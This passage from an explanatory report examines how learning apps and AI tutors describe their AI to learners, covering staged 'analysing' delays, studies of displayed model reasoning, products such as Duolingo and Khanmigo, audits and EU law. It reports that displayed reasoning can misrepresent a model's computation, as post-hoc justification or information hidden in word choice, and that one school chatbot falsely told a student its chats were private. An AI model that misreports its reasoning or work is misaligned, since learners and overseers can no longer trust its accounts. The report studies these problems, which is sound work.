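The paper's advice partly conflicts with this warning, because it also recommends messages such as "analyzing your request…" to make waiting seem normal and preserve trust. Such a message is false if the answer is ready and the program is only holding it back.

The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) objects in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”* that artificial delays trick people into believing a chatbot is considering their question more carefully than it is. He acknowledges the researchers' warning but thinks they should have used their finding to teach people that AI does not think like a person. He compares the delays to the drawn-out progress bars on websites that sell background checks, and concludes that chatbots should answer as fast as possible. A longer version, *AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026), proposes a law under which chatbots would have no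 humanlike qualities unless the user switched on a "deception mode" for that session.

Elgan's objection is convincing when a company hides the delay, but it does not justify making every answer as fast as possible. A learner who tries to recall a word before seeing the answer may benefit from a pause without believing anything false about the AI. The app could display, "The answer will appear in nine seconds. Try to write it yourself first." If the delay still helps when learners know its purpose, the company has no need to disguise it; otherwise, the benefit probably depended on the false impression.

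### Words shown during the wait

Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, come closest to testing the wording of an activity message. They analysed ratings from 194 adults who watched videos of a chatbot answering questions about astronomy, either almost instantly or after a delay based on the answer's length. Half the videos included a message in which the chatbot said it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, if the answer was instant, or generating the answer with "my latest AI model", if it was delayed. Both messages were fictional, because the researchers had prepared the answers in advance.

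| Average rating (1 to 7) | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency, all answers | 3.30 | 3.84 |
| Trust, instant answers | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Trust, delayed answers | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The "analysing" messages significantly raised perceived transparency. People who saw them agreed more strongly that they had access to a great deal of information about how the system worked, even though the messages were all of one kind and untrue. The messages raised trust significantly only when answers were instant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people now expect chatbots to take time, so a fast answer needs more explanation than a slow one. If that is right, a learning app with a fast algorithm could truthfully explain its speed instead of adding a delay.

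The researchers had chosen the wording partly for its appeal. In a preliminary test, ten students ranked several styles, and a detailed first-person message did best overall. The message originally mentioned a "pre-trained model". Some students found this confusing or impersonal, and one wanted to know that the model was up to date, so the researchers changed it to "my latest AI model". A company that tests its messages only for appeal could end up with a false message in the same way.

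*Watching AI Think* tested longer messages in a different setting. Cox and colleagues asked 234 adults to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. One group received only a short suggestion, while the other two first saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds. The chatbot said it aimed to be empathetic and supportive in the emotional style, and would rely on evidence and reliable knowledge in the expert style.

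| Average rating | No panel | Emotional style | Expert style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35 | 49 | 39 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 62 | 65 | 72 |

Compared with no panel, the emotional style significantly raised warmth and emotional responsiveness, and the expert style significantly raised the score for understanding and trust. Three of the four questions behind that score asked whether the chatbot understood the person, so it is not a pure measure of trust. Competence did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's summary, people saw the expert style as competent, but that finding comes from written comments.

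The group without a panel also had no five-second wait, so its lower scores may partly reflect the faster reply. The emotional-style and expert-style groups waited equally long, so the wait cannot explain why emotional responsiveness was significantly higher with the emotional style.

The "thinking" did not influence the advice, because a separate instruction produced it and the instruction for the final suggestion was the same in all three groups. One participant still took the expert panel as confirmation that the advice came from reliable sources. Others were disappointed, like the dating site's users when visible effort led to a poor match. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

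### What an activity message asserts

These experiments used several kinds of claim, and a learning app can combine them in a single message. "Our AI is studying how you learn" suggests that the AI is working, that it is doing a lot of work, and that the work concerns this learner. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

| Claim | Example | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
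| Work is under way | "Checking your answer" | The result is not ready yet | A timer keeps the message on screen after the result is ready |
| The work is extensive | "Running a deep analysis" | The app examines many records or possibilities for this result | The app looks up one or two stored numbers |
| The work concerns this user | "Personalising your next lesson" | The learner's own data can change the lesson | Every learner gets the same lesson |
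| The app senses mood or attention | "Adapting to your focus" | The app measures a valid sign of attention and uses it | The app does not measure attention, or ignores what it measures |

The invented vocabulary app shows "Analysing your answers" for three seconds, which implies that work is under way. If its calculation takes five milliseconds, the message is true for less than 0.2% of that time. With a chatbot tutor, the same message could be true for ten seconds or more while the language model prepares its reply.

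A tester can use a browser's developer tools to see when the result arrives from the company's server. If it arrives after 0.2 seconds and the "analysing" animation continues for three, the app is adding a delay. The server might also wait before sending the result, which a tester could confirm only from the company's code or records. A message that always lasts exactly three seconds, whether the learner has answered one question or a hundred, is a reason to suspect a timer.

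The claim that the work is extensive is harder to test because "deep" has no agreed meaning. The vocabulary app could truthfully say, "Comparing your rating with 400 exercises", when it is applying one short formula 400 times, which takes milliseconds. If the number scrolled slowly up the screen, learners could overestimate the work even though the figure was correct. Buell and Norton's fourth experiment gives little reason to expect learners to respond very differently to a small amount of work and a large one.

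An "analysing" message can imply that the app is using the person's own answers. The dating site gave this impression falsely when it cycled through people's chosen traits before showing a match that did not depend on them. A tester could check a learning app for the same fault by comparing the lessons given to two accounts with different answers.

Even if the lessons differ, the message may make them sound more personal than they are. Two learners could both have a rating of 1,200, even though one struggles with verbs and the other with spelling. An app that uses only the rating will treat them identically. "Using your rating to choose the next exercise" would be true for both, but "Analysing your mistakes to find your weak points" would be false.

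The claim that an app senses mood or attention requires a signal, such as a camera image or the time between answers, a sound way to infer mood or attention from that signal, and an effect on what the app does next. An app could measure long pauses and still misinterpret them, since a learner who stops for 20 seconds may be distracted or thinking hard. It can avoid guessing at the cause by showing only the measurement, as in "You took longer than usual on the last five questions." Schools have another reason to question claims about mood, because EU law bans most uses of AI to infer emotions in education.

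Learners may easily believe such claims, as people believed in the imaginary webcam AI in the study by Kosch and colleagues. A tester could deny the app access to the camera and microphone. If the app still claims to follow the learner's expression, the claim is false. A vaguer claim about "focus" might rest on pauses or typing speed, so the company would have to say which signal the app uses.

### The missing test in a learning app

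None of these experiments took place in a learning app, and there seems to be no published controlled test of activity messages in one. The existing results may not carry over, because most participants used or watched a system once, while someone who practises every day sees the same message thousands of times and may stop noticing it or come to resent the delay. A three-second message before each of 20 daily exercises adds up to about six hours of waiting a year.

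A suitable experiment could assign learners to four versions of an app for a month:

- results with no added delay
- a three-second delay with a plain animation
- the same delay with "Analysing your answers"
- the same delay with a true and useful message, such as "Before you see the result, decide how sure you are"

Comparing the two versions with animations but no useful question would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the wait. The researchers would also plant a few wrong corrections to see whether the words helped learners tell right corrections from wrong ones or only made them accept more of both. Afterwards, the researchers would give learners the right answers.

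## Experiments with the displayed reasoning of language models

A designer writes an explanation panel's text in advance, so the company can check it before any learner sees it. A language model generates new displayed reasoning for each question, and usually nobody reads it before the learner does. Learners can also take this reasoning as a worked solution or as a record of how the AI found its answer, and it can do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

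Learners often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI does not pass the raw reasoning to apps that use its models. Developers can read the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them to show users a summary, partly because the raw text might contain harmful content. Anthropic also returns a summary, and many of its models omit even that by default. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, the summaries for the Claude 4 models were written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. A learning app built on such services may therefore show one model's summary of another model's reasoning, and the summary can omit the step that contained the mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) adds that ordinary users have no established way to inspect reasoning for errors, because products such as ChatGPT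 hide the intermediate steps.

### Whether the text matches the computation

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's reasoning can misrepresent the computation behind its answer. The model may settle on an answer early and then produce a plausible justification. It may need to generate text to do the calculation, even though the words describe something else. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would not notice.

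Each problem needs its own test. To catch invented justifications, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They also alter individual steps of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and paraphrase the reasoning to see whether performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of such tests. They note that OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some situations than that of an earlier model. Anthropic's scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

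Tests with hints may exaggerate how unfaithful a model's displayed reasoning is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the objection that a model with a limited computation budget may omit a hint because its reasoning text is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This distinction matters less to a learner, because in either case the text leaves out a reason that affected the answer.

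Even a complete text may not reveal which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off a model's solutions after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change it makes:

importance = share reaching the answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

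In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar steps questioning whether it had made an error. The first changed nothing, but the second led to a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. Other AI models that read the solutions could only partly identify the important steps. Du and colleagues tested small models, so larger ones may behave differently. A step with no effect on the model can still be essential to a proof, so a student should not skip it.

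### Five formats for difficult exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how displayed reasoning affects people who cannot easily check an answer. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's competitive engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

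The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
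|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's full reasoning distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw two-sided explanations (d' of 0.57 and 0.54, against 0.16 for people who saw only the answer). Compared with the answer-only group, those who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers but practically the same share of wrong ones. These figures do not support the contrast Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

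The paper also reports "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% with full reasoning and 40.9% with two-sided explanations, although the paper says that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw two-sided explanations (53%, compared with 46% when they saw only the answer). But each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, as large as the difference itself. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with full reasoning is stronger evidence, at a little over two standard errors.

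Two-sided explanations may work by showing people where to look for errors. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the explanation included a warning that a sign error in one step would lead to another of the listed options, and a reader could check that step. But the model produced objections to every answer, right or wrong, so someone who uses an app daily might learn to ignore them.

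As with the grammar app's panel, which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people still accepted its answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with full reasoning and 66% with two-sided explanations.

Other formats may help too. Palod and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. They also cite research by Bo and colleagues in which several ways of reducing overreliance made people more cautious but did not help them rely on AI more appropriately.

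Participants often misjudged what the explanations showed. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with about 57% for the full reasoning. Yet a separate model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, using only the question and the answer. Participants also accepted more wrong answers with these explanations than with any other format.

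People accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing text makes errors harder to detect. But people rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

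### When people know something the AI does not

A learner may know things that a chatbot tutor does not, such as which notation their textbook uses. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether displayed reasoning makes people give such knowledge less weight. They asked 752 people to decide whether to hire invented job candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct one.

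In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidates' ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, which had more weight than either of the other ratings in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

One group saw no reasoning, only the message "AI is thinking". A second saw a brief line of reasoning. The third saw a longer version with three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

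| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, people had extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two phases (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people had information the AI lacked, showing them its reasoning increased their agreement with it by about four percentage points. This effect was small but statistically significant, even though people had committed to a decision first and knew what the AI was missing. When both had the same information, the increase was smaller, and for brief reasoning it was not quite statistically significant.

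The length of the reasoning did not detectably affect agreement, so a company cannot assume that a shorter display would avoid the problem. But the extensive version mostly added more ways of reaching the same conclusion, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to longer text that raised doubts.

Accuracy rose significantly less from the first phase to the second for people who saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But the reasoning had also modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when agreeing with the AI was usually the right choice. This left the people who saw it less room to improve in the second phase, which may explain part of the difference.

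### Errors planted in the reasoning

In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning was sensible but lacked a fact. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people notice when the reasoning itself is faulty. Each of 800 people saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or contained an error that the researchers had planted by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or description.

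| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People found missing steps much harder to notice than the other errors. A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the screen, but readers can notice a missing step only if they know it belongs there. Park and colleagues also suggest that some people may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they had not really been fooled.

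Participants who noticed a planted error gave the AI an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for mistakes.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with cautious wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone did not significantly affect trust or agreement.

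These percentages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, in which people reported errors about 58% of the time. They seem to also include the explanations without errors, where any reported error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, as well as worse at finding real ones. A chatbot tutor should still avoid the word "obviously" in a step that might be wrong.

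An app could have a second AI check the reasoning before learners see it. Park and colleagues tested six models on this task. They caught 70 to 94% of the contradictions but only 30 to 68% of the missing steps. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% in a further test, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound explanations.

### AI-written explanations of technical charts

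Language models can also explain other AI systems. A learning app could use one to describe a chart of the learner's progress. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such explanations on 128 people. Participants looked at seven technical charts, such as a heatmap showing which part of a circuit board had led an AI to suspect a defect. They saw each chart once by itself and once with text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from an image of the chart and some facts about the system.

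On a 5-point scale, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the AI's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant. People who seldom used AI explanation tools gained the most.

The researchers did not test whether people understood the charts correctly or could spot a wrong prediction. They acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding and recommend comprehension and error-detection tests for high-stakes uses. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with several paragraphs of extra text, and the difference could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time on the chart.

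The researchers had also instructed the model to mention any relevant accuracy improvements in its explanations. Its description of the circuit-board heatmap included the claim that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after seeing these figures without understanding the chart any better. A fairer test of the explanation would give both groups the same accuracy figures.

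### What a learner must know to benefit from worked steps

Students want a method from a tutor as well as an answer, and an app that hid the steps to prevent misplaced trust would also hide the method. Suppose a chatbot solves the equation 3(x − 2) = 12 like this:

3x − 2 = 12

3x = 14

x = 14/3

A learner who knows that the 3 multiplies everything inside the brackets can find the mistake in the first line, and may remember the rule better as a result. But a learner who does not know the rule could learn a false one from the same three lines.

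That learner could still find out that the answer is wrong by putting 14/3 into the original equation, which gives 8 instead of 12. This requires only arithmetic and knowing that a solution must make both sides equal.

People can check a step if they know the rule behind it, but to notice a missing step they need a sense of what a complete solution looks like. For example, if a chatbot solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x, it gets x = 5. Substituting 5 makes both sides equal 25, so the answer passes the check, but the equation has a second solution, x = 0. To notice the gap, a learner has to know that dividing by x is allowed only if x is not zero.

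The exam experiment suggests that people can benefit from displayed reasoning steps even when they cannot solve the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer.

| Participant's view of the problem | Correct judgements, answer alone | Correct judgements, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% |
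| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% |

The groups are small, especially the first, and participants judged their own knowledge. They also had a secondary-school grounding in the subjects. The researchers avoided recruiting people without that background because they might have found all the explanations equally hard to understand. The improvement in the bottom row therefore may not extend to beginners.

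People may not check reasoning steps even when they can follow them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divided solutions to school-level word problems into self-contained steps, each with its goal and assumptions, and let users click to see which earlier steps each one relied on. In an experiment with 80 people, the group that saw this format found it easier to use and more useful than the other group found ordinary reasoning. But they judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 37 people who saw the new format, 13 recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning. The new solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

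Instead of more text, a chatbot tutor could give the learner one check, such as "Put x = 14/3 back into the equation. Do both sides match?" This would expose the mistake without requiring the learner to trust the chatbot or find the faulty line. To test whether learners also learn from the check, researchers could give one group the check, another the full reasoning and a third only the answer, then have all three solve new equations without help a week later.

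## What learning apps on the market say about their AI

In most of the experiments, researchers wrote or chose the explanations, but in apps on the market, companies decide what to tell learners. Much of what outsiders know about these apps comes from the companies' own blogs and help pages, where companies publish what suits them. Screenshots don't show why a company chose a message or how it affects learners, and apps change so often that a documented screen may already be gone. Still, comparing an app's screens with what the company says elsewhere can show what learners are not told and which claims they could check.

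### How Birdbrain works

Duolingo's Birdbrain does not choose exercises itself. It estimates the chance that a learner will get each one right, and a separate program, the Session Generator, uses the estimates to build a lesson. The engineers' article in IEEE Spectrum describes how the first version worked:

1. Birdbrain estimated an exercise's difficulty by adding up the difficulty of its features, such as the type of exercise and the words in it.
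2. It combined this with an estimate of the learner's ability to predict the chance of a correct answer.
3. After the answer, it adjusted both estimates, much as the Elo system does.
4. The Session Generator used the new predictions to select exercises for the next lesson.

The standard formula for a model of this kind is the Elo formula without the chess constants:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

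As an invented example, suppose a learner's ability is 1.5 and an exercise has three features with difficulties of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The total difficulty is 1.2, which gives the learner a 57% chance of answering correctly. If they get it wrong and the update step is 0.1, their ability falls by about 0.06 and the difficulty of each feature rises by the same amount. Their chance of answering the same exercise correctly is then 52%.

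Exercises share features, so a mistake on one also raises the estimated difficulty of others with the same words, for every learner. People complete a billion exercises on Duolingo each day, so a single mistake would have little effect. But if many people struggled with a word, another learner's estimated chance of answering correctly could change overnight.

The neural network that replaced this version updates within minutes instead of once a day. It can detect that someone is good at the past tense but struggles with the future tense. It also uses data from unfinished lessons, which the first version didn't use. However, nobody could work out its predictions by hand from the published description.

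Neither this article nor Duolingo's blog post about Birdbrain gives the chance of success that the Session Generator aims for, so outsiders cannot check the claim that exercises are at "just the right difficulty level". According to the blog post, Birdbrain was personalising just over 20% of lessons in late 2020.

Duolingo tested both versions on some of its learners before releasing them to everyone. According to the engineers, each version led learners to spend more time on exercises and reach harder material sooner. The article gives no figures. Reaching harder material sooner is also weaker evidence of learning than a separate language test would be.

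### What Duolingo's learners see

In a blog post about difficult exercises, Duolingo says that learners "might not even know" that the app is adjusting the difficulty, so it added a short message at the top of the screen to tell them when an exercise was hard. It reports that learners then studied for longer and were more likely to return the next day and to start a trial of the paid version. One learner said that mistakes felt less bad after a warning.

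The label is brief and may inform learners, and it can encourage them without making the AI sound clever. But Duolingo compared it with no label, so the results don't show whether learners benefited from the information or only from the encouragement. Duolingo could find out by showing some learners the same label on randomly chosen exercises.

Learners can partly check the label by counting their mistakes. If they got 60% of 50 labelled exercises right and 85% of 50 unlabelled ones, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so the labelled exercises would very probably be harder for them. They still would not know how the app decided which exercises were hard.

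Duolingo's most detailed explanations are about language. The Explain My Answer button opens a short comment on the learner's answer. It became free on 1 January 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Duolingo makes its AI-powered ‘Explain My Answer’ feature free for all users*. One screenshot in Duolingo's announcement shows a learner who has correctly translated "a suitcase" as *una maleta*, and the app explains that *maleta* is feminine, so it takes *una*. A learner can check this explanation in a dictionary, but it does not cover why the app chose the exercise.

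The announcement never mentions AI, but it says the feedback accounts for what "learners like you" find difficult, such as grammatical gender for English speakers. The comment about *maleta*, however, would suit a learner with any first language. A tester could make the same mistakes in Spanish courses for English and French speakers and see whether the explanations differ in content as well as language.

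Duolingo used to show learners more of its estimates. According to Duolingo's *How we learn how you learn*, the app had strength meters when it launched in 2012. The meters were based on each word's half-life, the time after which a learner has a 50% chance of remembering it. With a half-life of four days, for example, the chance is 50% after four days and 25% after eight. A right answer doubled the half-life and a wrong one halved it. The company later developed a statistical model to estimate half-lives. Because it published the model, outsiders could re-examine it, as Ilídio, Ghinis and colleagues (2026) did in *Revisiting Half-Life Regression for Explainable and Personalized Spaced Repetition in Duolingo*.

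### What Khan Academy says about Khanmigo

Khanmigo is a chatbot tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy. Before using it, people must accept a list of risks, including that AI can be misleading and make mathematical errors. Khan Academy sets out these risks in its statement on responsible AI. The warnings are true, but they apply equally to every answer, so they cannot help a student tell which answers are wrong.

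Khan Academy's *How do the Large Language Models powering Khanmigo work?* explains that these models predict the most likely next words, and advises users to check textbooks and other sources. This is a fair account of language models in general, but it omits much that is specific to Khanmigo. DiCerbo writes in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that the tutor uses a calculator for numerical problems and consults human-written hints and solutions. Khan Academy also instructs the model to write out all the ways a student might have reached their answer, in text that students can't see.

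A student who read only the help page might therefore expect worse arithmetic than Khanmigo produces. They might also overlook a weakness that Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* acknowledges: Khanmigo sometimes misjudges a student's work even when its own calculation is correct. Showing part of the hidden text could help students catch these mistakes. For example, if Khanmigo asked, "Did you subtract 2 before dividing?", students could correct it because they know what they did.

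Students may also assume that an AI tutor can see their record on the same website. Khan Academy reports that, in its product tests from October 2025 to April 2026, Khanmigo could see the current problem but did not automatically have information on how the student had been doing. Adding a summary of recent work increased correct answers to the next problem by 3.4%, and offering to review missing skills increased them by 2.7%. During the tests, two classmates could have used versions of Khanmigo with access to different information about them. A student could ask Khanmigo which recent problems they got wrong and compare its answer with their record.

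The published figures are hard to check. Khan Academy reports a 97.5% chance that the summary of recent work is an improvement. But if 608,000 conversations were split evenly between two versions, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, so a gain of 3.4% should be practically certain. The reported chance may be lower because many conversations came from the same students or had no next problem, but Khan Academy's post doesn't include this information.

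Better answers within a session also do not necessarily lead to more learning over a year. Barshay (2026) reports on a large study in which access to Khanmigo did not improve maths performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone (*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*). In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan concedes that the first version changed learning less than many at the organisation had hoped.

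### A pronunciation score

ELSA Speak rates users' English pronunciation. Its help page says that the "nativeness score", from 0 to 100, measures how close a learner's pronunciation is to that of native speakers. That description doesn't specify which native speakers, and people from Glasgow and Dallas sound very different. The page also warns that scores vary between attempts and that background noise can affect them.

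Learners can measure some of this variation by playing the same recording to the app ten times. If the scores range from 74 to 82, a rise from 76 to 80 is no evidence of progress. Consistent scores could still be wrong, so learners would also need to find out whether people understand their speech better.

Learners can understand their score without being able to use the feedback. In *Teaching ESL pronunciation to international teaching assistants with the ELSA Speak app*, Gracia (2025) found that learners benefited from continuous practice but sometimes had trouble understanding the app's feedback.

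ELSA Speak's claims about results are harder to check. Its *Evidence-based AI technology for measurable English speaking improvement* cites "internal studies" that found statistically significant improvements after sustained practice, but such improvements can still be small. If the studies used the app's own scores, learners might also have learned to score higher without becoming easier for people to understand.

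### A hand-made map of mathematics

Math Academy is an online maths course that calls its software AI. In *Scraping Bits Podcast #107*, Skycak describes the software as an expert system rather than machine learning. Its main component is a map of which topics depend on which others, and Skycak says in *How Math Academy Creates its Knowledge Graph*, "We handcraft it."

According to Math Academy's *How It Works*, new students take a test that finds the boundary between what they know and what they don't. The software updates its estimates of their knowledge after every task and uses them to schedule reviews. Work on an advanced topic also counts as partial practice of the simpler skills within it. For instance, a student who solves 3x + 2 = 14 has practised subtraction and division, so the software might postpone a review of those skills.

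Math Academy explains that students can choose any topic its software has unlocked. The locks therefore show students which topics they are ready for, according to the software's estimate. A student who is offered quadratic equations but can't multiply out brackets has good reason to doubt that estimate.

The detailed calculations remain unavailable to outsiders. In *The Tip of Math Academy’s Technical Iceberg*, Skycak argues that publishing the general method does little to help competitors, because anyone who tried to build it would run into "a mountain of complexity". An outsider trying to verify the company's account would face the same complexity.

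| Product | What the learner sees | What the company publishes elsewhere | What the learner could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duolingo's exercise selection | A label on hard exercises | An outline of Birdbrain, without the target difficulty | Whether labelled exercises produce more mistakes |
| Duolingo's Explain My Answer | A comment on grammar or vocabulary | Sample screens | The grammar, in a dictionary or textbook |
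| Khanmigo | Warnings about errors, then a conversation | Hidden checks and product tests | The mathematics, and whether it knows their record |
| ELSA Speak | A score from 0 to 100 | A definition of the score and claims from internal studies | Whether the same recording gets the same score |
| Math Academy | Locked and unlocked topics | The general method | Whether they are ready for an unlocked topic |

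### Teachmate's assessment of itself

Schools choosing software often have to rely on the supplier's own account of it. Teachmate, an AI platform for teachers, says more than 380,000 educators use it. After England's Department for Education updated its safety standards for generative AI in January 2026, Teachmate published a table setting out how it meets each one.

In five of the table's 11 entries, including those on cognitive development and mental health, Teachmate says the standard does not apply because only teachers use the product. That may be correct, but the company decides both which standards apply and whether it has met them. Its chief executive and chief technology officer also worked with the department to develop the standards, so they should understand them well, but they are not independent judges of their own product.

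Some entries are easier to check than others. A school can see whether the platform carries advertising. Teachmate says that it tests its tools rigorously, but the table gives no results. It also says that it uses no tactics "designed to" keep people on the platform, but a school cannot observe intention. The only certificate it mentions is Cyber Essentials, which concerns cybersecurity. No entry covers what the product tells teachers about how its AI reaches a result.

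### Independent audits

No published independent audit seems to have systematically tested whether learning apps describe their AI correctly. *TEAS* (2026) notes that educational AI has no certification process like those for textbooks, and recommends inspections that do not rely on the supplier's own interface or figures.

The closest thing to such an audit, *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025), covers only five products: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye, an art tool for people with disabilities. It compares the companies' claims with policies, earlier research and, where possible, the researchers' own use of the products through children's accounts.

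Some of the claims were false or poorly supported. MagicSchool's chatbot told a student that their conversations were "private", although the company's policies let schools read them. The chatbot may have generated this false statement itself, so checking only the text written by the company's staff could have missed it. MagicSchool also advertised a 28% improvement in the number of students meeting literacy expectations in one school district, without explaining how it had measured this. Grammarly promoted its detector of AI-written text as a way to verify students' work, but warned teachers not to rely on it alone.

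Atabey and colleagues focused on privacy and children's rights and did not test whether explanations matched the calculations behind them. They describe their five cases as indicative, not comprehensive. The products also changed during the research. For example, Microsoft had restricted Copilot to adults but announced in May 2025 that it would be available from age 13.

*Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning* (2026) reports another evaluation, which looked at explanations more directly, but in tools from a research programme called AI-ALOE. Four people rated the tools against a set of design guidelines, two per tool. The tools explained their feedback to learners more often than they described the underlying models, and they scored poorly on openness about data. Duolingo similarly explains its grammar corrections in more detail than its choice of exercises.

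An auditor could check Birdbrain if Duolingo gave access to its records. Before the company used the model to choose exercises, it logged the model's predictions and compared them with learners' answers. With similar logs, an auditor could repeat that comparison and check whether the exercises labelled as hard were the ones with a low predicted chance of a correct answer.

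## Which learning apps the law obliges to explain themselves

Most consumer learning apps have no legal duty to explain how their AI chooses exercises. European Union (EU) law requires explanations mainly when an AI's output has serious consequences for someone, such as a grade or a refused college place. A pupil using an app at school may therefore have a right to an explanation that someone using it at home does not.

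### How the AI Act sorts learning software

The EU's AI Act bases its duties mainly on what people use a system for. It bans a few practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems and requires some disclosure from others, such as chatbots. It sets no requirements for the rest. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an early estimate that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

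The Act's definition of AI includes expert systems, so it probably covers Math Academy's software, which uses a hand-made map of topics. It is less clear whether the definition covers an app that uses only the Elo formula, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some simple prediction methods. A company might therefore advertise "our AI" even though the law does not treat its software as AI.

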